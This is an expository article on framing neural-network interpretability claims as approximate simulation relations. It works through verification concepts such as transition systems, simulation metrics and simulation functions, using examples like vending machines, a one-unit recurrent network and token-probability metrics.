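# Stating interpretability claims as approximate simulation relations with error bounds

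## Interpretability claims and the idea of one system simulating another

An interpretability claim is a statement that some human-readable description captures what a neural network computes. Researchers usually make these claims in prose and back them with examples. Computer scientists use a stricter notion, the simulation relation, to state that a simple system captures a complicated one. It pairs the states of the two systems and requires every move of one to have a match in the other. Control engineers later loosened this into the approximate simulation relation, which only requires matched states to agree within a fixed distance. The following sections examine whether interpretability claims can take this form, with a stated error that someone can prove or at least estimate.

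### Networks, activations and mechanistic interpretability

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies a fixed arithmetic rule to it and passes a new list on to the next layer. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a network with L layers computes

a⁽⁰⁾ = x, and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L,

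where x is the input and a⁽ᴸ⁾ the output. The lists a⁽ˡ⁾ are the network's activations. In a language model the input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score for each token that might come next. No programmer writes the constants inside the rules f⁽ˡ⁾; training sets them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

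An engineer can print every activation in a network and still not know how the network gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe that computation in terms a person can follow. The description may be a program, an automaton, a causal model or a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour). From here on, "explanation" means any of these.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. It describes language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero, which left few connections to interpret. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The explanation of the circuit for this task is that it finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end. An early layer produces one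 signal that indicates a quotation mark and another that records its type. An attention head in layer 10 (attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another) then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies its type forward, and the model predicts the matching mark.

### What the usual claim omits

By the field's standards that is a good explanation. As a statement that could be true or false, the one-sentence version is incomplete.

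The claim does not specify its domain, the set of inputs over which it holds. The domain could be every Python file, files like those in a test set, or only lines with a single string. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) makes it a rule that "the domain is part of the claim". Somani studied quote closing and a related task with brackets in a model the size of GPT-2, and repeatedly found small circuits that were nearly exact but failed somewhere beyond the data used to extract them. An exact bracket circuit had to keep all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

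*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in the stand-in networks that many interpretability researchers study instead of the original. These are trained to reproduce a layer's numbers using a few active units, called features, each with a text label. In one stand-in for GPT-2, the lists of the 20 strongest features before and after a single word was swapped for a synonym had an average overlap of only 0.37 (features on both lists divided by features on either list). Other stand-ins were more stable, and some of the instability comes from the original network, whose next-token prediction changed on 21% of these rewordings. Still, an interpretation based on one sentence may not hold for a paraphrase of it.

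The usual claim also omits how closely the explanation fits. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour under study. Even with an aggregate score in that range, the circuit and the network can disagree completely on a particular prompt, which may be the one a safety auditor cares about.

It also matters where inside the network an explanation fits. Suppose one program closes strings by looking up the opening quote mark and copying it, and another counts the marks of each type and chooses whichever has an odd count. Given `"hello`, both output a double quote. Given `"it's`, the lookup program still outputs a double quote, but the counting program has no answer because it finds one mark of each type. Comparing outputs on simple strings therefore cannot show which program a network resembles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*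 (2025) argues more generally that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, criticize the standards for judging explanations as ad hoc. They want to check that every step of an explanation tracks the corresponding component of the network, as well as checking the final answer.

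Finally, a reader needs to know what would refute the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the common statement "this head is an induction head" has a meaning, but that a sceptic cannot tell from it whether the researcher has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences (after A B C A B it helps to predict C). According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for failure, and many current claims do not meet this standard. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to a mismatch between evidence and wording. A researcher switches off a circuit, sees the behaviour change on the prompts tested, and writes that the circuit is the key mediator of the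 behaviour. The experiment supports the observation about those prompts but does not rule out other routes through the network.

Somani improved on this by restating the quote-closing claim over a predetermined list of 1,280 prompts. On each prompt, the circuit must make the same choice between a single and a double quote as a short reference program; all other tokens are ignored. One disagreement would refute the claim, and an automated check of the whole list found none. The check also showed that removing any one of the circuit's three connections changes the choice on 640 of the prompts. But Somani first rebuilt the model, removing its normalisation steps and replacing attention heads with programs, so the result holds for the rebuilt model and has not been proved for the original.

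### Transition systems and exact simulation

Somani's statement compares final choices. Comparing two systems step by step requires describing both in the same format. Verification researchers use the transition system, which consists of a set of states, labelled moves between them, one or more starting states, and an observation for each state, which is what an outsider can see while the system is in that state. Randour, in *Modeling systems*, uses the example of a drinks machine with the states pay, select, beer and soda. It starts in pay, and inserting a coin moves it to select. Modellers choose the observations according to what they want to study.

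Two such machines illustrate how the comparison works. Both take a coin, serve tea or coffee, and return to idle when the customer collects the cup.

- **Late** moves on a coin to one state, *ready*, where the buttons for tea and coffee both work.
- **Early** moves on a coin to one of two states, and the customer has no say in which. In *ready-T* only the tea button works, in *ready-C*, only the coffee button.

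The display reads "ready" in all three of these states. In the idle and serving states, too, the two machines have matching displays.

Now let R be a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state of system A and t a state of system B. R is a simulation relation from A to B if

1. every starting state of A is paired with some starting state of B;
2. paired states have the same observation;
3. whenever R contains (s, t) and A can move from s to s′ under some label, B can move from t under the same label to some t′ such that R contains (s′, t′).

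If such an R exists, B simulates A. With Early as A and Late as B, R can pair each state of Early with the state of Late that has the same display, so both *ready-T* and *ready-C* are paired with *ready*. Late simulates Early because all three conditions hold. Whichever state a coin leads to in Early, Late can move to *ready*, which allows whichever drink comes next.

Early does not simulate Late. A coin takes Late to *ready*, and Early must match this by moving to *ready-T* or *ready-C*. From *ready-T* it cannot match Late serving coffee, and from *ready-C* it cannot match Late serving tea. A bisimulation is a single relation that satisfies the conditions in both directions, so there is none between these two machines. Yet they can produce exactly the same logs, since each can repeat the sequences "coin, tea, collect" and "coin, coffee, collect" in any order for as long as customers keep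 coming. Somebody who compared only the logs would call the machines equal and miss that Early gives the customer no choice.

### Why verifiers want such a relation

Suppose B simulates A, and take any run of A. Its starting state has a partner in B, and condition 3 guarantees that B can match each move of A, so B has a run with the same observations. Therefore, if no run of B shows a forbidden observation, no run of A does either. The verifier can establish that A never shows one by checking only B, even if A has billions of states and B has five.

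The small system has to simulate the large one, so in an interpretability claim the explanation must be able to match every move of the network. This ensures that some properties of the explanation also hold for the network, but not all. For example, "no drink appears before a coin" holds for Late and therefore for Early. "A customer who has paid can get coffee" also holds for Late but is false for Early, because a one-way simulation doesn't guarantee that the same options stay open. Preserving that kind of property requires a bisimulation.

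The large system may even have infinitely many states, as any system of real numbers does. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) describes the usual construction, which divides the state space into finitely many cells and allows a move from one cell to another whenever some state in the first moves to some state in the second. Consider a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks by a fifth at each step, with the cells *low* (below 0.5) and *high* (0.5 and above). The allowed moves are *high* to *high* (0.9 goes to 0.72), *high* to *low* (0.6 goes to 0.48), and *low* to *low*. These three moves cover every possible run, and none goes from *low* to *high*, so a low number never becomes high again.

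They also allow a run that stays high forever, although the real number falls below 0.5 within four steps. Coarse descriptions allow runs that the real system cannot produce. This is safe for proving that something never happens, but a failed check may be a false alarm.

When the system involves chance, the result that carries over is a probability. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), a controller that meets its specification with some probability on the abstract model meets it with at least that probability when translated to the real system.

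### Hybrid systems and the end of exact matching

Vending machines have a few separate states. Many engineered systems are hybrid, meaning they combine quantities that change continuously with switches that jump between settings. The standard example is a heated room, where the temperature drifts and a thermostat turns the heater on or off when the temperature crosses a threshold.

Condition 2 is too strict here because it requires identical observations. If the model gives 20.00 degrees while the room is at 20.01, the pair violates the condition, just as it would if they were five degrees apart. No sensor or physical constant is accurate enough to pass such a test for long. Pappas (2009), in *Approximations of Discrete, Continuous, and Hybrid Systems*, calls exact relationships restrictive and not robust for systems that interact with the physical world. Engineers who work on such systems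 therefore replaced "the same observation" with "observations within a fixed distance ε of each other", which makes the exact relation the special case ε = 0.

Neural networks have the same problem for a related reason. Their activations are real numbers, many of their units switch between regimes depending on the sign of an input, and an explanation simple enough to read will almost never reproduce those activations exactly. Requiring an exact relation would therefore rule out nearly every useful explanation of a network's internal values.

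The approximate relation also includes the details missing from the quote-closing explanation. The starting states fix the inputs, the distance ε sets how closely the network and the explanation must agree, and the pairing specifies the internal points where they must agree. A single move of the network that the explanation cannot match refutes the pairing.

### The parts that exist

Several groups have built parts of an approximate simulation claim for neural networks, mostly without using the vocabulary of simulation. Palumbo and colleagues define maps from activations to symbols and back, and estimate from samples how often the network and the explanation disagree at each step. They test this on small transformers trained on modular addition and on logic formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. *ReGA* (2025) clusters the internal states of large language models into a finite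 set and estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies. The result is a transition system, but it comes with no guarantee about transitions that never appeared in the data. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces attention heads with short programs whose attention patterns overlap with the observed ones by up to 99% on average, also measured on samples.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) derive circuits with provable guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs. Ladner and Althoff describe this as work on vision models. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that when one model summarises a second and the second summarises a third, the first model's error relative to the third is at most the sum of the two errors, provided the experiments on the three levels are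 compatible.

The work of Ladner and Althoff comes closest to a full simulation relation with a proved bound. For single layers of GPT-2 and of some larger open models, they prove an upper bound on the gap between the layer and its readable stand-in, over a continuous set of inputs around a given sentence. To extend this to the whole network, they would have to show that everything one block can output lies inside the input set assumed for the next block. Their sets are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and they present the full chain as a plan. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have completed it, or to have stated any claim about a large language model as a full simulation relation with a proved bound. Even a completed chain would bound only the reconstruction error. It would not show that the features' labels are right, because those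 come from a separate procedure in which another language model summarises the inputs that activate each feature.

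## Approximate simulation relations and how their precision is computed

The standard definition of an approximate simulation relation comes from Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*. They worked on safety verification, which checks whether any run of a system can reach an unsafe observation. At the time, engineers could do this only for systems with a few continuous dimensions. Girard and Pappas proposed replacing a large system with a small one, bounding how far apart the observations of the two can get, and checking that the small one always stays farther than that bound from any unsafe observation.

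### The definition

Approximate simulation compares two transition systems, A and B, with the same labels and the same kind of observation. Girard and Pappas add a distance d between observations and call the results metric transition systems. They also add a distance between states, which matters mainly for proofs about infinite systems. For temperatures, d can be the difference in degrees, and for lists of activations, the straight-line distance. Labels have no distance, so a move labelled "coin" must still be matched by a move labelled "coin".

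Now fix a number ε ≥ 0. An approximate simulation relation of A by B, with precision ε, is a simulation relation with a looser condition on observations. Every pair (s, t) in the relation R must satisfy two clauses:

1. d(observation of s, observation of t) ≤ ε;
2. as before, B can match every move of A from s with a move from t under the same label, and the new states also form a pair in R.

If R also relates every starting state of A to some starting state of B, then B approximately simulates A with precision ε. An approximate bisimulation relation also satisfies clause 2 with the roles of A and B swapped.

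ε appears only in clause 1, but clause 2 extends the bound to every later step. Even two states with identical observations cannot form a pair in R if A's moves can force B more than ε away, at the next step or any later one. Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, prove by induction that B can therefore follow any run of A and stay within ε of it at every step, however long the run.

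The choice of d also determines which errors are allowed. In the hybrid systems of Girard and colleagues, two observations in different modes are infinitely far apart, so the modes must match exactly and only the continuous readings may differ. The same approach would suit an explanation that includes both a category, such as the type of a quotation mark, and a number.

### A network that stores the last symbol

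A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its activations forward. Consider one with a single activation x, which starts at 0 and changes on each symbol u (either 0 or 1) by the rule

x′ = 0.25x + 0.75u.

Someone who watched it run might offer the explanation "it stores the last symbol". Written as a transition system, this explanation has two states, q = 0 and q = 1. It starts in q = 0 and moves to q′ = u. The symbols are the labels of both systems, the observations are x and q, and the distance is |x − q|. Here is a short run:

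| Symbol read | x | q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.938 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.809 | 1 | 0.191 |

Four steps say nothing certain about the fifth. For that we need a relation. Let R contain every pair (x, q) with x between 0 and 1 and |x − q| ≤ 0.25. The starting pair (0, 0) belongs to R, and clause 1 holds with ε = 0.25 by construction. For clause 2, subtract the two update rules:

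x′ − q′ = 0.25x + 0.75u − u = 0.25(x − u).

Both x and u lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1 and the new gap is at most 0.25. The new x is a weighted average of x and u, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The relation therefore holds after every step, and ε = 0.25 works for sequences of any length. No smaller ε works, because if the first symbol is 1, x becomes 0.75 and q becomes 1.

R needs the condition that x stays between 0 and 1. Without it, R would contain the pair x = 1.25, q = 1, whose gap is also 0.25. On reading a 0, that pair moves to x = 0.3125, q = 0, whose gap is more than 0.25, so the relation fails. The network never reaches 1.25 from its starting state, but the proof has to include this fact.

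The precision also depends on the number the explanation attaches to each state. Using 0.125 and 0.875 instead of 0 and 1 gives ε = 0.125 with the same two states. Keeping track of more past inputs reduces ε further. Girard (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, describes a general construction in which each abstract state is a sequence of the last N inputs. Its observation is the value the real system would reach from a fixed source state on those inputs. For our network, N = 2 and a source of 0.5 give four states and ε = 0.03125. Each additional input in the sequence divides ε by four and doubles the number of states. The construction works because the effect of the network's past fades over time (a stability condition). The number of states can grow quickly as ε shrinks. In Girard's five-dimensional model of road traffic, a precision of 0.1 requires 59,000 states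 and a precision of 0.001 requires 4.8 million.

### The tightest precision

A relation that works for ε = 0.25 also works for ε = 0.3, so the smallest ε is the informative one. Girard and Pappas define the simulation metric from A to B as the infimum of all ε for which B approximately simulates A with precision ε. For the one-unit network and its last-symbol explanation, this metric is 0.25.

If B simulates A exactly, the metric is zero. The converse can fail for infinite systems, so Girard and Pappas prove it under regularity conditions, such as a compact set of starting states and a continuous observation map. Finite systems always meet these conditions.

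The metric is a one-way distance. Of the two drinks machines described earlier, Late simulates Early but not the reverse, so the distance is zero only from Early to Late. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *S³*, use both directions to judge finite abstractions of continuous systems. The forward metric, from the system to its abstraction, is zero when the abstraction covers everything the system does. The reverse metric measures how far the abstraction's extra runs deviate from the system's real ones. In the earlier example of a number that shrinks by a fifth at each step, with the cells *low* and *high* split at 0.5, their definitions give a forward metric of 0. The reverse metric is 0.5, because the abstraction can stay in *high* forever while the real number shrinks towards 0.

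That forward value of 0 depends on the choice of distance d. Peper and colleagues measure the distance from a number to the nearest point of its cell, which is zero whenever the number is inside. Pola and Di Benedetto (2012), in *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, treat the whole cell as the observation, so a number can be as far from its cell as the cell is wide. They prove that the simulation metric is at most the width of the widest cell, 0.5 in this example, and that it approaches zero as the cells are split. The same cells and pairing can therefore yield an ε of 0 or 0.5, so a stated precision means little without the d used to compute it.

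Some systems have no finite precision. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that starts anywhere from 1 upwards and doubles at every step. The distance between any two numbers that share an abstract state also doubles at every step, so one of them is eventually more than ε from the abstract value. The paper therefore lets the tolerance vary with the state. If the tolerance is a third of the abstract value, the abstract states 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and so on suffice, each covering the interval from one power of two to the next. A varying tolerance can also reduce the number of abstract states when a fixed ε exists. On the range from 1 to 16, one specification needed 8 abstract states with a varying tolerance, but would need 32 with a fixed ε small enough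 to satisfy it everywhere.

Chaining two relations adds their precisions. Suppose B approximately simulates A with precision ε₁, and C approximately simulates B with precision ε₂. Pair a state s of A with a state r of C whenever some state t of B is a partner of both. By the triangle inequality, the observations of s and r are within ε₁ + ε₂. Any move from s has a match from t, which has a match from r, so clause 2 also holds. If a larger network follows our one-unit network to within 0.1 on all inputs, then "it stores the last symbol" describes the larger network with a precision of 0.35 or better. Approximate simulation at a fixed ε is therefore not transitive. Twenty links with a precision of 0.01 each guarantee only 0.2 overall. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues, 2022) proves the same rule for a looser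 definition that also lets the labels of matched moves differ by a set amount, and those amounts add too.

### From reachable sets to bisimulation

Girard and Pappas place the simulation metric in a hierarchy of four distances. In order of increasing strength, they are:

- the reachability metric, which compares the sets of observations that the two systems can ever produce and ignores their order;
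- the language metric, which compares whole runs with the same labels and takes the largest gap at any step;
- the simulation metric;
- the bisimulation metric, the tightest precision of an approximate bisimulation.

Each is at most as large as the next in the list, so an upper bound on any of them also bounds those listed before it.

The reachability metric would be enough for a safety check, but computing it requires the reachable set of the large system, which the engineer hoped to avoid computing. The language metric is also difficult to compute because, as Girard points out, choosing the best match for a run may require knowing the whole run in advance. With a simulation relation, B's matching moves can be chosen one at a time, so the simulation distance is easier to compute even though it is stronger.

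What one pays for this is a bound that can be much too large. Girard has a small example with three systems whose observations are numbers. The first shows 0, then 1, and then either 2 or 4. The second also shows 0 and then 1, but it has two separate states that show 1, one leading only to 2 and the other only to 4. The third shows 0, 1, 3. The first and second systems differ in the same way as Late and Early, so their language distance is 0, yet their bisimulation distance is 2. Between the first and third systems both distances are 1. By the language metric the second system is the better copy of the first, and by the bisimulation metric the third is. (For deterministic systems the two metrics agree, and this discrepancy disappears.)

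The three stronger metrics also let an engineer simplify a system part by part, which the reachability metric does not. Under these metrics, when components run side by side and synchronise on their shared labels, combining their approximations gives an approximation of the combined system.

### Computing the precision of finite systems

For finite systems, a direct algorithm checks whether B simulates A with a chosen precision ε. It starts by listing every pair of states, one from A and one from B, whose observations are within ε. It then removes each pair in which A has a transition that B cannot match by reaching a pair still on the list. Removing one pair can leave another without a match, so the algorithm repeats this step until a full pass removes nothing. The remaining pairs form the largest approximate simulation relation with precision ε, and B simulates A with that precision if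 every starting state of A is still paired with a starting state of B.

Let A be Girard's first system, B his second, and ε = 1. The first pass removes the pair of A's middle state and the B state that leads only to 2, because A can move to 4 and the gap is then 2. It also removes the pair of A's middle state and B's other middle state, which leads only to 4, because A can move to 2. The next pass removes the starting pair, because B no longer has a move that matches A's first move. With ε = 2, all these pairs remain.

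To avoid guessing ε, one can give every pair a number instead. Let f₀(s, t) be the distance between the two observations, and repeat

fₖ₊₁(s, t) = max{ f₀(s, t), max over A's moves to s′ of [ min over B's matching moves to t′ of fₖ(s′, t′) ] }.

The value fₖ(s, t) is the largest gap that A can force within k moves when B's replies keep the gap as small as possible. These values never decrease as k grows, and their limit is the directed branching distance. The pairs whose distance is at most ε are exactly those that remain after the striking-out procedure. Each starting state of A has a smallest distance to a starting state of B, and the simulation metric is the largest of these distances. For finite systems, the iteration stops after a number of rounds polynomial in the problem size.

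With infinitely many states, the computation may never stop. For the one-unit network, take the pair x = 0.1, q = 0. Its successive values are 0.1, 0.225, 0.24375 and 0.2484, which approach 0.25 without reaching it. The worst input is a string of zeros followed by a 1, and each extra zero raises the value slightly. The value for the starting pair (0, 0) reaches 0.25 after one round and stays there, but proving that it always will takes an argument that covers all rounds, since checking finitely many is not enough.

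### Simulation functions

Girard and Pappas provide such an argument by settling for an upper bound. A simulation function V assigns a non-negative number to each pair of states so that

- V(s, t) is at least the distance between the two observations;
- for every move of A from s to s′, B has a matching move from t to some t′ with V(s′, t′) ≤ V(s, t).

If V is at most ε at some pair, B can keep V at or below ε forever, and the observations also stay within ε. So for any ε, the pairs with V ≤ ε form an approximate simulation relation with that precision. Using V in the same worst-case calculation over starting states gives a bound on the simulation metric. The branching distance is the smallest simulation function, and any other gives a valid bound that may be loose. For the one-unit network, with x between 0 and 1, the constant function V = 1 is a simulation function but gives only the bound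 ε = 1.

A better choice is V = max(|x − q|, 0.25). It is never below the gap. After any symbol the gap is at most 0.25, so the new V is exactly 0.25, which cannot exceed the old value. The bound is the value of V at the starting pair, which is 0.25. The gap |x − q| alone would not work, because it starts at 0 and jumps to 0.25 when the first 1 arrives. The floor of 0.25 allows for the error that new input can cause at each step. In this example V also equals the branching distance, so it gives no looser a bound than that distance would, but this is rare in real problems.

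Girard and Pappas (2005), in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, use functions of the same form for pairs of linear systems with bounded disturbances. V is the larger of a constant α and √(zᵀMz), where z lists the states of both systems and M is a matrix. The square root accounts for differences that die away over time, and α accounts for those that the disturbances keep renewing. The conditions on M are linear matrix inequalities, which standard solvers handle efficiently. A function of this form always exists for stable linear systems.

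Simulation functions descend from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove, without solving a system's equations, that the system stays near its resting point. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at rest, positive elsewhere and never increases as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is an example. A simulation function does the same for two systems, but uses the gap between them instead of the distance from rest. It need not be zero anywhere, as the floor of 0.25 shows.

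The two systems also have different roles, because A can make any move and B responds to it. Girard and colleagues compare a simulation function with a robust control Lyapunov function, which requires a single control input that works against every possible disturbance. The requirement on a simulation function is weaker, because B's move can depend on A's.

### What the calculation costs and what it saves

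There is no general method for constructing a simulation function. Peper and colleagues note that constructing one can be difficult, especially for nonlinear systems, and neural networks are nonlinear. They instead evaluated the reverse metric numerically over at most five steps, which took between 2.4 and 84 seconds per abstraction for three systems with two or three dimensions. They also designed a smooth substitute that takes about 0.01 seconds, but on one system its correlation with the true value fell from 0.88 at one step to 0.52 at five. With the settings they used, the substitute can be used to tune an abstraction but does not prove a bound.

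Their results also show that the metric, because it measures the worst case, can favour a grid that is worse on average. For a simple vehicle model divided into a million cells, their optimised grid had a worst-case reverse gap of 10.15, against 9.10 for a grid from an older method, but its average over all cells was lower, at 0.93 against 1.10.

A simulation function can greatly reduce the computation needed to verify a system. Girard and colleagues studied a robot that a controller steers around a plane in six modes, each with six-dimensional dynamics. Their reachability computation on the full model did not terminate. They then replaced the robot with a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and found one simulation function, with a floor of 0.4, that works in every mode. The computation on this simpler model terminated and, with a margin of 0.4, proved that the robot stays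 forever in a ring around the origin.

Girard and Pappas (2007) demonstrate their method mainly on a 100-dimensional linear system with a circular unsafe region. Six of the dimensions are unstable, meaning that small differences grow with time; the other 94 are stable, with randomly chosen dynamics. Girard and Pappas first kept only the six unstable dimensions. They solved a Lyapunov equation to get a bisimulation function, used it to compute a bound on the error, and widened the unsafe circle by that bound. The small model's reachable set overlapped the widened circle, so the check was inconclusive, although the original system is safe. They then kept ten dimensions, adding the four stable ones that decay most slowly. The bound shrank and the reachable set no longer overlapped the widened circle, which proved the original system safe. On a 700 MHz computer, the ten-dimensional analysis took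 about 4 seconds, including the calculation of the error bound, compared with 51 seconds to compute the reachable set of the full system.

The six-dimensional model might have been good enough if the unsafe region had been further away. Girard and Pappas conclude that the larger a system's safety margin, the smaller the model that can prove it safe. The same is true of the one-unit network. The two-state explanation with ε = 0.25 is enough to show that x never lands between 0.4 and 0.6 after any symbol, because it confines x to within 0.25 of 0 or 1. x also never lands between 0.1 and 0.15, but the two-state explanation is too coarse to show this, so the four-state version that remembers two symbols is needed.

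## Describing a network and its explanation as two comparable systems

The steps, labels and observations are less obvious for a language model than they were for the one-unit recurrent network, so anyone stating a claim about a language model as an approximate simulation relation has to choose them. Two people who start from the same sentence about a circuit can choose differently and end up with claims of very different strength.

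### Steps

A language model has steps of at least three sizes. The smallest is a single layer. A larger step is a pass through all the layers, which produces one token. If the model works as an agent, a step can also be an action, such as running a command, which can require hundreds of tokens.

If each layer is a step, a run is one forward pass and ends after the last layer. This suits a claim about a circuit, but layer boundaries are partly arbitrary and need not separate one intelligible operation from the next. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that a computation spread over several layers can often be flattened into fewer, and that some known circuits cross layers.

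The claimant can group layers into blocks instead. Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the explanation into the same number of components, compare these one to one, and make every claim relative to that grouping. For the quote-closing explanation, the layers before layer 10 could form one block, which finds and records the opening mark, and the remaining layers could form a second, which copies the mark's type forward. The claimant is then making a claim about what the activations contain at the boundary between the blocks, but not about how either block works inside.

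If each step is one token, a run is a piece of text. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) models text generation this way, with the last K tokens as the state, where K is the length of the model's context window. In a Markov chain, the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. A claim about these steps describes how the text develops but doesn't cover how the model computes each token.

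If each step is an action, what happens next also depends on the environment. Whoever makes the claim must either include the same model of the environment in both systems or treat the environment's responses as labels. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates abstractions at this scale by two worst-case errors, one in the rewards and one in the probabilities of the next abstract state.

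### States and modes

If the steps are layers, a state consists of the activations and the layer number, because each layer applies a different rule. If the steps are tokens, the state can be just the text in the context window, which determines all the activations. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about 10^4,699 possible states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that only a small share of these sequences are meaningful and that few tokens can sensibly follow any one of them. This helps with estimates from samples, but a proof for every input cannot ignore the other sequences, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability.

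The explanation therefore has to merge states, but not every way of merging them works. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) uses a condition called lumpability, which requires all the states merged into one abstract state to have the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state next. Otherwise the next abstract state depends on details that the explanation has discarded. According to the paper, lumpability "can always be arranged, at the cost of enlarging the abstract state space". This matters for an interpretability claim because the enlarged explanation may end up as complicated as the network.

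Whether merging works can also depend on the conditions the system runs under. *Software in the natural world* (2024) finds that a coarse description can stop being self-contained, in one of the several senses it studies, when the process leaves its stationary (long-run) distribution. An explanation fitted to ordinary text could likewise stop being self-contained on unusual prompts.

An abstract state can also have several possible successors, as the cells *low* and *high* did earlier. *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (2024) takes this approach for networks trained to imitate physical systems. It finds the transitions between cells by computing every state the network can reach from each cell in one step under any permitted external input.

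Many networks also have a natural division into modes. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network's arithmetic is linear, apart from added constants, so each pattern of active units acts like a mode of a hybrid system. Take a network with two units that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

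When x < 0, both units are off and y = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and y = x. When x > 1, both are on and y = 1. The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, never occurs. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

If every ReLU pattern had to match exactly, as modes did in the earlier hybrid systems, the explanation would need a mode for each pattern the network uses and would be unreadable. Observing only a few units whose switching has a clear meaning is more practical. For many language models, the modes are only an analogy. GPT-2, for example, uses a smooth relative of the ReLU, and its attention heads multiply activations together.

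### Labels and starting states

Labels are the events that both systems respond to. For the recurrent network, these were the input symbols. In a single pass through a language model, no new input arrives after the prompt, so every later move can have the same label, "next layer".

Both systems can start in a single blank state and take the prompt as their first label, so that the network's run on a prompt is compared with the explanation's run on the same prompt. If each prompt were a starting state instead, the network's run on one prompt could be paired with the explanation's run on another, because the definition only requires each starting state of the network to have *some* partner among the explanation's starting states. The set of prompts allowed as first labels is the domain of the claim.

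When a model generates text, whoever makes the claim must also decide whether to treat each new token as a label. If tokens are labels, they come from outside, both systems read the same text, and the observation can be the probabilities each system assigns to the next token. The relation must then hold for every text in the domain, including texts the model would almost never write. If tokens are not labels, each system samples its own tokens and continues from them, so the comparison is between the texts they write. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) makes a similar distinction between physical devices whose next operation someone selects from outside and devices that select it through their own internal readout.

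### Observations and their metric

A standard formula, the softmax, turns a language model's scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule then picks a token. An observer can look at the scores, the probabilities or the chosen token. The following examples, with only two candidate tokens, show how much the choice matters:

| Network's scores | Explanation's scores | Largest score gap | Probability gap | Same top token? |
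|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 1.9 and 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
| 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 10 | 0.00005 | Yes |
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 102.0 and 101.9 | 100 | 0 | Yes |

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a metric on raw scores can give a large error even when the probabilities are identical. A metric on the top token doesn't measure how confident the model is, and it can count a tiny difference as complete disagreement.

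Palumbo and colleagues compare discrete outputs, either the top token or the set of the k highest-scoring tokens. If the distance between two outputs is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, any precision ε below 1 requires them to match on every input. Palumbo and colleagues instead relax the claim by letting the outputs differ on a small share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Their tolerance is therefore a disagreement rate p, although they write it as ε.

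The probability gap in the table is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, objects that this metric "treats all non-identical observations as equally distant". If the network assigns probability 1 to "large" as the next word and the explanation assigns probability 1 to "big", the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the explanation had assigned probability 1 to "seven". Nixon prefers the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between "large" and "big" is set to 0.1, the Wasserstein distance in this example is also 0.1. However, using this metric requires researchers to choose the distances between words and justify them.

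If the observations used to compare two systems omit something that matters, no choice of metric can make up for it. Nixon proves a bound on how much an agent's reward can change when one merges situations with similar observable futures. In a standard test problem called Tiger, there are two doors, and the agent gains 10 points for opening the right one and loses 100 for opening the one with a tiger behind it. The reward depends on the tiger's location, which the observations do not include, and Nixon calls the bound vacuous for this problem.

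### Sampled tokens

Text generation alternates between continuous and discrete changes. The activations vary continuously, then the model selects one token and starts the next pass from there. Selecting a token can magnify a small error. In the first row of the table, the scores differ by only 0.1, but two systems that always choose the top token would choose different ones and continue with different texts. A bound on the difference in scores before selection therefore doesn't limit how much the systems can differ afterward.

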